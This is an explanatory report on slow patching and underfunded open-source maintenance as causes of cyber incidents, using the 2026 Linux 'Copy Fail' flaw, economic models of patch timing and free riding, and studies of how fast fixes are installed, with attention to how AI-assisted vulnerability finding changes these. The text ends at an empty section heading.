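# Slow patching and underfunded open-source maintenance as causes of cyber incidents, and how AI changes them

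## How a software flaw becomes a fix, and how a fix reaches users

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another user's files or taking control of a machine. A patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Many attackers break in through vulnerabilities that have a patch, on machines whose owners have not installed it. Others use flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and build into their own products. Often a few unpaid people maintain this software. Both weaknesses are older than today's AI models, but language models can now find vulnerabilities and write both attacks and fixes. AI companies, software developers and researchers disagree about whether this makes an existing problem bigger or creates a different one.

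An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an input that only shows the flaw is real, for example by crashing the program. News reports often use the phrase for finished exploits too. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use, or outsiders know about, before a fix exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public and has a fix, but some systems haven't installed it.

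### The stages, and one flaw that passed through them

CERT/CC is a US centre that passes vulnerability reports between the people who find flaws and the organisations that must fix them. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the process into phases from discovery to deployment. For open-source software, it helps to also separate the day a fix appears in public source code from the day users can get it in a release, because the two may be weeks apart.

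Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel that became public in April 2026, went through every stage in a little over a month. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and most users get it from a distribution such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which packages it with other software and sends out updates. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine. Most dates below come from the security company Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*.

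| Stage | Who does the work | Copy Fail, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, user or developer | Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, with help from an AI scanning tool |
| Private report | The finder | 23 March |
| Triage | The project's maintainers or security team | After 23 March |
| Writing and testing the fix | Maintainers, sometimes with the finder | Before 1 April |
| Publication in source code | Maintainers | 1 April |
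| Release | Distributions and product makers | From about 30 April at most major distributions |
| Installation | Administrators, users or automatic updaters | From then on, machine by machine |

A maintainer reviews changes, fixes flaws and publishes releases for an open-source project. In coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw to the maintainers privately and withholds the details for an agreed period, called the embargo, while they make a fix. Embargoes commonly run for up to 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains that Google's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team adopted a fixed 90-day deadline for this reason. A poor report can also cause delay. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires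 reports to include the affected versions, a description of the problem and a way to reproduce it, and developers may abandon a report if its sender stops answering questions.

Triage means deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how urgent it is. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, advises maintainers in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* to sort each report into one of four kinds: a vulnerability, an ordinary bug, a feature request, or software working as intended. A single report may take hours or days to evaluate, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, and maintainers often do this in their spare time. Individual reports are hard to remember when there are many of them. Six weeks after Lee's report, someone asked Greg Kroah-Hartman,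 a senior kernel developer, whether it had included an exploit or explained how serious the flaw was. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Re: Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, answered that he did not remember, as it was "months and hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

OpenSSF tells projects to prepare fixes privately, because an observant attacker who sees a fix being tested in public may work out the flaw before users have an update. Few people can then check the fix, so it may fail to close the hole or may break something else. Project Zero's researchers have several times found that a first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. Kernel developers repaired Copy Fail quickly by undoing an optimisation from 2017, and the change was in the main source code nine days after Lee's report.

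Kernel developers may hold a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only so that others can test it and prepare to roll it out. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the security team's role ends once the fix is in the main source code, and that the team announces nothing. A separate group of kernel developers issues the CVE record, the public entry that gives a disclosed vulnerability its standard number. Copy Fail got its number on 22 April, three weeks after the fix. The delay matters because many organisations watch CVE records and do not follow each project's own announcements.

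The record was also easy to overlook. Copy Fail was one of 168 vulnerabilities to which the kernel team gave severity scores on 25 April, according to Solar Designer's count in *Re: CVE-2026-31431: CopyFail* (2026), a post on the public oss-security mailing list. It scored 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8.

Linux distributions are responsible for releasing the fix to users. They support older kernel versions that their customers rely on, and each of these needs a backport, a copy of the fix applied to that version. Tenable lists fixed versions in seven older series of the kernel. Theori published the flaw and a working exploit on 29 April. The next day, *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from the EU institutions' security team, CERT-EU, listed no fixed kernel from any of the major distributions CERT-EU had checked. Ubuntu's makers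 first sent out a stopgap that switched off the affected component, then shipped repaired kernels.

A fix protects a machine only once it is running. Ubuntu's automatic updates apply security fixes within 24 hours, but as Stanescu (2026) explained in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*, a new kernel also needs a reboot, which interrupts whatever the machine is doing. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in real attacks (Coopersmith, 2026). A listing requires US federal civilian agencies to fix the flaw by a set date, which CyberInsider reported was 15 May in this case, but CISA can only urge everyone else to do so.

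### What attackers learn from a published fix

A patch changes the faulty code, so it shows where the fault was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, call the patch a "roadmap to the bug". Attackers compare the versions from before and after the fix to work out what the flaw was and how to trigger it, a technique usually called patch diffing. They can read the change directly in open-source software, but for a closed product such as Windows they compare the compiled files, which is harder because compilation strips out much of what makes source code readable.

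Publishing a fix quietly offers limited protection. Project Zero says a public source patch is usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when nothing marks it as a security change. OpenSSF advises maintainers that withholding the details of an attack gains users a few days at most, and often nothing. In May 2026, SiCk (2026), an outsider, described in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* building an exploit for a related kernel flaw from the public fix alone, five days before the planned disclosure.

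Maintainers cannot avoid this, because users need the changed code to be safe. Users were protected because comparing the old and new code was slow work that few specialists could do. Attackers also have more reason to do it than defenders. An attacker may spend weeks on one promising patch, while an administrator with hundreds of updates to install can rarely study any of them closely.

### Release delay and installation delay

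The patch gap is the time from a fix becoming public to its installation on a given system. Writers often use the phrase for only part of that time. Google's browser developers, in Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, mean the period between a fix entering Chrome's public source code and its arrival in a stable update. Many others, according to Willis (2025) of Project Zero, start the clock at the update's release and stop it when the user installs it. Xiao and colleagues apply the phrase to both periods. It is clearer to give each its own name:

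- **Release delay** is the time during which a fix is visible in public source code but has not shipped to users.
- **Installation delay** is the time from the shipping of a fix to its installation by the user or organisation.

The patch gap is the release delay plus the installation delay. Different people control them, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. According to Google's description of its process in 9to5Google, Chrome's developers spend the release delay testing the fix, deciding which versions need a backport, and waiting for the next scheduled update. During that time, users can do little except switch off the vulnerable part, if they know about it. The installation delay depends on whoever runs the machine. With Windows, almost all of the gap is installation delay, because Microsoft keeps its source code private, so attackers see a fix only when the update ships.

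Fixes take longer to reach users when a product contains other companies' code. Willis uses "upstream patch gap" for the period when a supplier has a fix but the maker of the finished product has not yet included it. With Copy Fail, most major distributions had a release delay of about four weeks, and administrators of Ubuntu and SUSE systems had no update to install until their distribution released one.

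How much the patch gap matters depends on the time to exploit, which is the time from a fix or disclosure to the first observed attack. If both clocks start when the fix becomes public, then for any one machine:

exposure to attack = patch gap − time to exploit

Suppose a vendor ships a fix 15 days after it appears in the source code, an office installs it 10 days later, on day 25, and attacks begin on day 20. The office is exposed for 5 days. If attacks begin on day 1 instead, the office is exposed for 24 days, and it would be exposed for 14 even if it installed the fix as soon as it shipped. If subtracting the time to exploit from the patch gap gives a negative number, the machine had its fix before the attacks began. The time to exploit is negative when attackers strike before the fix exists, and the exposure is then longer than the whole patch gap.

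Two sources can correctly report very different times to exploit for the same attack if they count from different starting points. CISA had evidence of attacks using Copy Fail by 1 May, so the time to exploit was at most 2 days counted from disclosure, but up to 30 days counted from the fix.

### Products built on code that nobody sold

A dependency is software that developers include in their own program and build on. For example, a company writing a payment app needs encryption, file compression and a way to read images, and open-source libraries already do all of this. Their licences generally disclaim any warranty and let anyone copy the code into a product for free. Each library may include others, so the finished product can contain code by people its makers have never heard of.

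A flaw in shared code can affect products built on that code. Arista, which sells network equipment, told CERT/CC that Copy Fail affected its CloudVision Portal product in limited circumstances, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). The note also suggests that the organizations involved in getting fixes to users are only loosely coordinated. CERT/CC notified 23 vendors and projects on 6 May, a week after the flaw became public, and two days later it still listed the status of 18 of them as unknown. The 18 included Ubuntu and Red Hat, which had both been working on fixes since April.

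The customer in such a chain has a contract with the seller, but the seller usually has none with the maintainers. Kroah-Hartman told users who wondered why the Copy Fail fix had not reached them to ask their distribution, if they were paying it for support. His own team is "not a formal body", according to the kernel documentation, and cannot sign confidentiality agreements. Solar Designer objected that one score among 168 was no warning. He argued that the kernel team knew this flaw would become prominent and could have notified the distributions directly, about a week before disclosure. He also held the researchers partly responsible. Both men have a point, because distributions sell timely fixes, but nobody upstream was obliged to give them the notice they needed to deliver this one on time.

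The kernel has a security team and named maintainers for its many parts. OpenSSF suggests that when a project has only one to five maintainers, they may have to handle every vulnerability report themselves, most likely without any security training. A company that depends on their code cannot demand a fix, but it can write one itself or pay someone to do it.

### A test for whether the problem is new

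AI amplifies the existing problem if these stages must handle more work or finish sooner, but known remedies such as more maintainers, quicker releases and automatic updates still work. It creates a new problem if an assumption behind current practice fails, so that even following that practice as fast as is realistic no longer protects anyone.

CNCF's account of AI-driven bug finding fits the first description. Reports pile up at triage. In projects that keep up with triage, they start to pile up at fixing, and CNCF expects the next backlogs at release and upgrading. More people and money at each stage would help, as they would have ten years ago.

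Coordinated disclosure is more fragile because it "presumes that discovery is scarce", as Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research. An embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the fix is out. One estimate cited in the review is that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. But if many people can find the same flaw by running similar models on the same code, the embargo mostly withholds information from users. Linux kernel developers have already changed their rules for this reason. A newer version of the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public.

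Monthly updates and gradual rollouts also assume, as Xiao and colleagues spell out, that experts need weeks to turn a patch into an attack and that there are few such experts. If AI cut that work to a day, the effect may differ from one system to the next. A browser whose makers publish the fix and the update together, and which restarts overnight, would still be reasonably safe, though its users would have less time to update. Medical devices and industrial controllers often have fixed maintenance windows, or firmware that only the vendor can change, and no realistic patching schedule would be fast enough for them. Their owners would need some other protection, such as cutting them off from the network. Restricting access to the strongest AI models could delay this, but only until an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's control, can do the same work.

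The hardest part to establish is whether the known remedies still work. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed remedies and found no source that had tested any of them against an attacker using a language model. The evidence for these remedies shows how well they work in general, and much of it dates from years when people rather than language models wrote the exploits.

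## Economic theory: why fixes are installed late and shared code is underfunded

Installing a fix takes staff time and can break a working system, so an administrator may have good reason to wait. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) called late patching "a rational choice" and tried to work out how long administrators should wait.

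### The risk of a bad patch and the risk of an attack

After a patch comes out, it looks safer with each day that other people run it without complaint. Over the same days, attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for using it, so the chance of a break-in on an unpatched machine rises. Beattie and colleagues advise administrators to patch on the first day when

p_fail(t) × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of a break-in

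Here p_fail(t) is the chance, t days after release, that the patch will prove faulty, and p_breach(t) is the chance that leaving the machine unpatched will lead to a break-in. If installing costs almost nothing, and cleaning up after a break-in costs C times as much as recovering from a bad patch, the rule simplifies to p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t).

To estimate p_fail, the researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18%. Three of the replacements were also faulty. Half of the 20 problems surfaced within 17.5 days, though one took 500 days. The curve of resolved problems bent at about 10 days and again at about 30, so they suggest patching at one of those two points.

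The researchers could not estimate p_breach in the same way, because it depends on the site. A public web server for a controversial political group attracts more attacks than a company server behind a firewall. Their advice to wait 10 or 30 days is therefore based only on how often patches fail, and it does not help an administrator who expects attacks within a day or two.

The rule is also only approximate, because it compares patching today with never patching, while administrators choose between patching today and waiting until tomorrow. Waiting another day makes sense if it lowers the expected cost of bad patches by more than it raises the expected cost of break-ins. In the 2002 data, waiting 17.5 days would have avoided about 9 bad patches in every 100, or roughly half a percentage point per day. If a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, waiting is worthwhile only while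 the chance of a break-in is below about 1 in 2,000 per day. Faster exploits raise that chance and so make the best day to patch earlier. Better testing by vendors has the same effect, because administrators then learn less by waiting. But if vendors respond to many AI-found flaws by rushing out poorly tested fixes, administrators will have more reason to wait at the time when waiting is most dangerous.

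Administrators may also overestimate how often patches fail. Adam Shostack, who worked on the 2002 study, wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that administrators remember bad patches but don't notice good ones. Some failures are also no reason to delay patching. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. An incomplete fix may leave a machine open to attack, but the machine would have been open without it too.

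The benefit of waiting also depends on other people installing the patch first. Beattie and colleagues admit in a note that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it, since nobody would be left to discover the bad patches.

### The harm that unpatched machines do to others

The administrator in this model counts only the losses at one site. But attackers can use a machine they control to attack others, and a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, does this automatically. Part of the harm from not patching therefore falls on other sites. Economists call this a negative externality, and pollution is the usual example. People who do not bear the harm they cause do too little to prevent it.

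Terrence August and Tunay Tunca built this into a model of software users in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006). Presenting an early version under the same title, Tunca (2004) described how users settle into two groups, those who patch and those who use the software without patching and make it riskier for everyone. Tunca told the magazine Government Technology that people skip patches because installing them takes time or means paying someone who knows how.

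August and Tunca compared four policies: leaving the decision to users, requiring them to patch, paying a rebate to those who patch, and taxing use of the software. For commercial software, a rebate works best when the risk of attack and the cost of patching are both high. If either is low, leaving the decision to users works best. Compulsory patching is not the best policy in any of these cases, probably because it imposes the full cost on people who gain little from the software, some of whom would stop using it.

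For free software, by contrast, a tax on use works best unless the risk and the cost of patching are both low, in which case a rebate works better. Free software attracts people who value it too little to look after it, and a tax would deter some of them. Such a tax would be hard to apply to open-source code, because anyone may copy the code and nobody is in a position to collect the tax. August, Dao and Kim later proposed that vendors charge users for the right to decide for themselves whether to install patches. Users who now skip patches out of habit would have to consider whether staying unpatched was worth the price.

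These theoretical results depend on how much damage one unpatched machine does to others. A worm can use one machine to infect many others, while a thief who breaks into a company to steal its records mostly harms that company and its customers. If AI makes attacks more likely while patching stays expensive, then in the model, paying users to patch is better than leaving the decision to them. If AI also makes patching cheap, leaving the decision to users may again be good enough.

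### Free riding on shared code

Some security work protects everyone who uses a system, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists call this a public good, and people who benefit without contributing are free riders. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled how much effort each party would put into such a system. Party i gains v_i if the system works, pays c_i for each unit of effort x_i, and chooses the effort that makes this as large as possible:

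P(F) × v_i − c_i × x_i

P is the probability that the system works, and F describes how the parties' efforts combine. Reliability may depend on the sum of the efforts, the largest effort ("best shot"), or the smallest ("weakest link").

When the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, only the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does any work, because it already does more than the others would find worthwhile. It still does too little, because it ignores what the others would gain from further work. As more identical users join, total effort stays the same, but the amount that would be best for the whole group grows.

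A widely used library fits Varian's model well, although Varian does not discuss open source. Suppose a security review of a library costs $50,000 and would save each of the 1,000 companies using it $1,000 in expected losses. The review is worth $1 million to the companies together, but none of them would pay for it alone. If one larger company would save $80,000, it will pay for the review and the others will benefit for free. But it will not pay for a second $50,000 review that would save it only $20,000, even if the others would save far more.

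In Varian's model, the work also falls to the wrong party when the one with the most at stake is not the one that can do it most cheaply. A bank might spend weeks repairing its own copy of an unfamiliar library when the maintainer could have fixed the flaw for everyone in an afternoon. Paying the maintainer would be cheaper for the users, but each of them does better if someone else pays.

A product that includes many libraries is closer to the weakest-link case, since one bad library may be enough to let an attacker in. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties with different costs join, because the party with the least reason to make an effort determines how reliable the whole system is. Extra money for a few famous projects may therefore do little to secure a product that also depends on an obscure one.

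Free riding is a bigger problem for writing fixes than for installing them. A company that installs a fix keeps most of the benefit, though other companies gain something too. A company that pays for a fix to be written shares the benefit with every other user of the code, including its competitors.

The model assumes that people work only for what they get out of the system's reliability. Many maintainers also enjoy the work or want the reputation it brings, which helps explain why free libraries exist. Those motives are probably stronger for writing new features than for sorting bug reports or backporting fixes to old versions, so maintenance may get too little effort even in a project with many contributors.

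Varian also considers legal remedies. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, a fine equal to the harm done to others produces the right amount of effort, if it falls on whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. In a weakest-link system, courts would instead have to set a standard of care and penalise those who fell below it. In open source, the person who can prevent a failure at the lowest cost is often an unpaid maintainer, who could quit if threatened with a fine. Making the companies that sell the finished products liable would avoid this and give them a reason to pay maintainers.

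Finally, Varian adds an attacker, who gains w if the system fails and pays d for each unit of effort. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the defender does just enough to make attacking pointless, and the attacker gives up. If c/v is larger, the defender has to do as much as possible and the attacker keeps attacking. An AI tool could change which of these happens if it helped one side more than the other, but not if it halved the costs of both. Maintainers of a popular library start from a weak position, because the attacker's gain, w, grows with every product that includes the code, while the maintainer's benefit, v, may not grow at all.

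### How faster attacks change exposure

The harm from flaws that already have fixes depends on three things, and a rough model multiplies them:

harm ∝ number of flaws × share exploited × share of systems still open when the attack is ready

AI could raise or lower the number of flaws, because AI tools that write code may add new ones and AI review before release may remove some. Every flaw that researchers find and fix gives administrators another patch to install and attackers another patch to study.

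The share of flaws that attackers exploit depends on cost, since they have no reason to use a flaw if writing the exploit costs more than a break-in would earn them. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that AI able to exploit flaws gives unsophisticated attackers capabilities far beyond their understanding. Cheaper exploits would also make small companies and obscure products worth attacking. But criminals still have to turn a break-in into money, so the share of flaws exploited may not rise as much as the cost of exploits falls.

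The share of systems still unpatched when an attack arrives depends on how soon it comes and how quickly administrators install the fix. AI could speed up both. But if the number of patches doubles and the staff does not, each patch may take longer to install. Attackers also have limited time, so they may use a smaller share of the flaws when there are more to choose from.

The effect of attack speed is easiest to see with the other factors held constant. Suppose that after a fix ships, administrators fix half of the remaining systems every h days, so a share of 2^(−t/h) is still open after t days. If an exploit appears on day T and attackers go on using it, the average exposure per system is

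exposure = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h) days

The factor 2^(−T/h) is the share of systems still unpatched on day T, and h/ln 2 is the average time those systems then stay unpatched. Their product is the patch gap minus the time to exploit, averaged over many systems, with those patched in time counted as zero.

The table applies the formula to two invented organisations. The slower one fixes half of its unpatched systems every 43 days, in line with one published median.

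| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Exposure if the exploit appears on day 30 | Exposure if it appears after half a day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 38 days | 62 days | 1.6 times |
| 5 days | 0.11 days | 6.7 days | 60 times |

Faster attacks increase exposure proportionally far more for the prompt organisation. When exploits took a month to arrive, it had fixed nearly every system by then, and its average exposure was under three hours. If exploits arrived in half a day, it would have to fix half of its remaining systems every six or seven hours to keep exposure that low. Few organisations could test and install updates that quickly.

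The slow organisation's exposure still rises by more days, 23 against about 6.6 for the fast one, and it remains about nine times as exposed. Moving from 43 days to 5 would cut its exposure by 38 days per system if exploits took a month, and by 55 days if they took half a day. Quick patching therefore becomes more valuable as attacks speed up, even though it no longer gives near-complete protection.

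The formula measures exposure from the fix's release, so it omits the release delay. If the fix is released 15 days after it appears in the source code, and an exploit follows half a day after that appearance, the prompt organisation's exposure rises to about 22 days, two-thirds of which is outside its control.

Real organisations do not fix machines at such a steady rate. They may update most machines quickly but forget a few for years, and attackers can still find the forgotten ones. Exposure also measures only how long a system is open to attack, and an attacker may never target it.

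### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Finding more flaws creates more patching work now, but it could reduce the work later if few flaws are left to find. Researchers have disagreed about this for more than twenty years. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws reduces harm at all.

His argument starts with a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, attackers learn of it too, and they do some amount of damage, C_pub, to machines that lack the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is damage from secret attacks, C_priv, followed by the usual damage once the flaw becomes public. With p_r as the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces expected harm only if

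p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p_r has to be above 50% if secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, and above 91% if they would do a tenth as much.

Rescorla estimated p_r from how quickly people found flaws in existing software. If each discovery left noticeably fewer flaws behind, the rate should have fallen as the software aged. He found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a convincing fall. His most favourable estimate was that half of the flaws would be found in about 2.5 years (about 3.5 elsewhere in the paper), but he could not rule out that the supply was not shrinking at all.

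Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the damage later than now. He discounted future damage by 3% to 12% a year and calculated that discovery by attackers would have to be 12% to 52% more harmful than discovery by researchers for reporting to be worthwhile. He thought this unlikely and recommended putting less effort into finding flaws and more into installing fixes. He noted that vendors of closed software might avoid the problem by fixing flaws without announcing them, but that open-source projects generally could not.

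*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) challenged Rescorla's data, which came from a US government database that often listed a flaw only for recent versions of a program, making old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead searched the source-code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, to find when each flaw had entered the code. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws that were there at the start fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. They estimated with a statistical model that people had found about 68% of these flaws by the end.

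The decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking for flaws, and the study did not measure how hard people looked. OpenBSD was also a favourable case because its developers prioritise security. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and 9 years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but newer code was not necessarily better than old code. A project can therefore remove the flaws in its old code and still add new ones with every release.

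The question became political in 2014, when the US government was debating whether its agencies should keep flaws secret for use in attacks. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, wrote that the answer depends on whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix removes a flaw an enemy could have used. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese researchers will mostly find different flaws, so fixing the ones Americans find will hardly slow the Chinese. The security expert Dan Geer had proposed that the government buy all the vulnerabilities on the market and have them fixed, a plan that makes most sense if flaws are sparse.

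Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but still favoured fixing almost all of them, because some are much easier to find than others and people searching separately tend to find the same easy ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Rescorla had assumed in his estimate that people find flaws in random order, which makes such coincidences look rarer than they are.

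AI may change how much attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlap. If each side finds a random 5% of a program's flaws, defenders will have found only 5% of the flaws that attackers know about, but if each side finds a random 90%, defenders will have found 90% of them. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, calls this a move from sparse to dense sampling and expects it to favour defenders eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches still reach users slowly.

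AI raises both sides of Rescorla's inequality. Public disclosure does more damage when attackers can quickly turn a fix into an exploit, so C_pub grows. But p_r also grows if attackers can run similar models on the same code. As p_r approaches 1, keeping quiet only delays the damage from disclosure and adds the damage from secret attacks. If the delay is likely to be short, reporting is better however large C_pub becomes.

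Practitioners disagree about whether the supply of software flaws will run out. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt service for securing websites, argues that a program contains a finite number of flaws and that each fix removes one. Its best guess was that projects with "the means and motivation" might remove as much as 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer as saying that "the defects are finite", but predicts that some will always remain and that finding them will take human expertise. According to Lbath and colleagues, others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never eliminate them all.

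The number of published vulnerabilities was still rising in October 2026, and many of the severe ones were in code at least ten years old. This does not settle whether the supply of vulnerabilities can be exhausted. Reports would surge before any decline if old code were being successfully cleared of vulnerabilities, but they would also surge if better tools were searching a supply too large to exhaust. A fall in reports would be convincing evidence that the supply was running out only if people were still searching the same code just as hard.

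Even if ISRG's forecast is right, it applies only to projects that can afford to find and fix their flaws. Free riding leaves many widely used libraries without the money or staff to do this. AI could therefore remove most of the old flaws from a well-funded browser while attackers use the same tools to find flaws in the neglected libraries inside other products.

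## Measurements of how fast fixes are installed

Published figures for how long organisations take to install fixes range from 9 days to more than six months. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers measure. Some count web servers, while others count laptops or whole companies. They may also measure from the fix's release, from a public warning, or from when a scanner first detects the flaw.

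### Web servers after Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that became public in April 2014, was unusually easy to track because anyone could test a web server for it from outside. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues began scanning the million most popular websites two days after the announcement. About 11% of the sites that offered encrypted connections (HTTPS) were still vulnerable. That share fell quickly for about two weeks and then levelled off, and about 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

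Those are shares of all HTTPS sites, including many that never had the flaw. The researchers estimated that between 24% and 55% of HTTPS sites were vulnerable at the start. The range is wide because they had no scan from before the announcement. On those estimates, between half and four-fifths of the affected sites had the fix within two days, and roughly 5% to 13% still lacked it after almost two months.

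Researchers ran an experiment on about 150,000 hosts vulnerable to Heartbleed, emailing some operators earlier than others. Patching was nearly 50% higher among the operators they had already contacted. Some operators seem not to have known that their servers were vulnerable, even though few flaws get as much publicity as Heartbleed did.

A scan reaches only machines that answer from the public internet, so it misses office computers and anything behind a firewall. Researchers also have to decide how to count a server that stops answering, because its owner may have switched it off without fixing it.

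### Programs on office and home computers

Internet scans can't measure how fast browsers and document readers are patched, so this takes records from the computers themselves. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used five years of data from 8.4 million computers running Symantec's security software to track 1,593 vulnerabilities in 10 common programs. In the median case, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the fix by the time an exploit came out. Fixes were installed faster for programs that updated themselves and on computers that belonged to security analysts.

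Some people installed a fix but stayed vulnerable. Two programs may each carry their own copy of the same faulty code, so fixing one leaves the other vulnerable. For 80 such vulnerabilities, the two programs' fixes came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118 days apart. Old versions of a program also remained on some computers after the new version was installed, and attackers could still use them.

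*Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019), a three-year study of 28,000 enterprises with 82 million client computers, found that companies patch faster than households. Fixes for 12 common client programs still took over six months on average to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines, and patching of server software was much worse. Lbath and colleagues still used the six-month figure in 2026 to describe the delay between a fix's release and its installation, probably because few people outside security companies can collect data on this scale.

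The client data in both studies came from Symantec's customers. A company that buys security software probably patches sooner than one that does not, so the true delays may be longer. Routers, printers and medical devices generally cannot run such software, so they are missing from the results.

### Fixes that have to pass through another product

When the flaw is in a dependency, the developers of each product that includes it must first update their own copy. Kula, German and colleagues (2018), in *Do developers update their library dependencies?*, examined more than 4,600 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and 2,700 libraries that these projects used. Of the projects, 81.5% had outdated dependencies. Outdated libraries are not necessarily vulnerable, but developers mostly did not respond to security advisories either. In a survey of developers whose projects had vulnerable dependencies,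 69% said they had been unaware of the problem. Others described updating as low-priority extra work.

GitHub's Dependabot automatically warns developers when a library they use has a known flaw. It sends these warnings only after GitHub's staff have reviewed the advisory, the public notice that describes the flaw and the affected versions. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, studied 288,604 advisories published from 2019 to 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or about 8%. Many of the unreviewed advisories concern software outside the package systems GitHub covers, which partly explains the low share.

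GitHub reviews an advisory sooner if the project's maintainers publish it on the site. The review usually takes longer if the advisory first appears in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list. Most advisories do not start with the maintainers. Segal and colleagues also found that projects whose maintainers publish their own advisories are more active and more likely to have a written security policy, though the differences were small to moderate. Users of a thinly maintained library may therefore get the warning later, even if the fix is already available.

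Some flaws never enter GitHub's database. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected 1,738 vulnerabilities in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. For 153 of these, about 9%, they found an advisory in the database of the security company Snyk but none in GitHub's.

Developers who hear about a flaw may still not know where their software uses the affected library. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, which sells dependency-tracking tools, as saying that speed "was never the bottleneck" with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. He said the library was hidden among thousands of dependencies, and that teams that filtered outgoing network traffic had more time to find it. A measurement that starts when a scanner detects the flaw leaves out the time spent on this search.

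### Fixes that fail

Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. They found that about 7% of the security fixes left the flaw partly open and nearly 5% damaged the software in some way. They also found that attackers who watched a project's source code could often learn of a flaw weeks or months before its disclosure.

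In the earlier example, which used the 18% rate of bad patches in Beattie and colleagues' data, waiting to install a patch was justified only while the chance of a break-in was below about 1 in 2,000 per day. If only 5% of patches cause trouble, and the problems surface at the same pace, that threshold falls to about 1 in 7,000. The comparison is rough because the two studies looked at different kinds of software and defined a bad patch differently, but it suggests that administrators who still wait for weeks are guarding against a smaller risk than they think.

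Afonso and colleagues tested fixes by running a proof of concept for each flaw, where they could find one, against the repaired version. In two of the collection's 965 packages, the latest release was still open to attack although the advisory listed it as patched. The true number may be higher, because a fix that stops one proof of concept may not stop a slightly different attack. A scanner that checks only version numbers would report either release as patched.

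A correct fix may not be enough if attackers exploited the flaw before it was installed. Heartbleed could have revealed the secret keys that websites use to prove their identity, so operators needed to replace their keys as well as update their software. Durumeric and colleagues found that only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and that 14% of those kept the same key.

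### Breaches and patching in 2025

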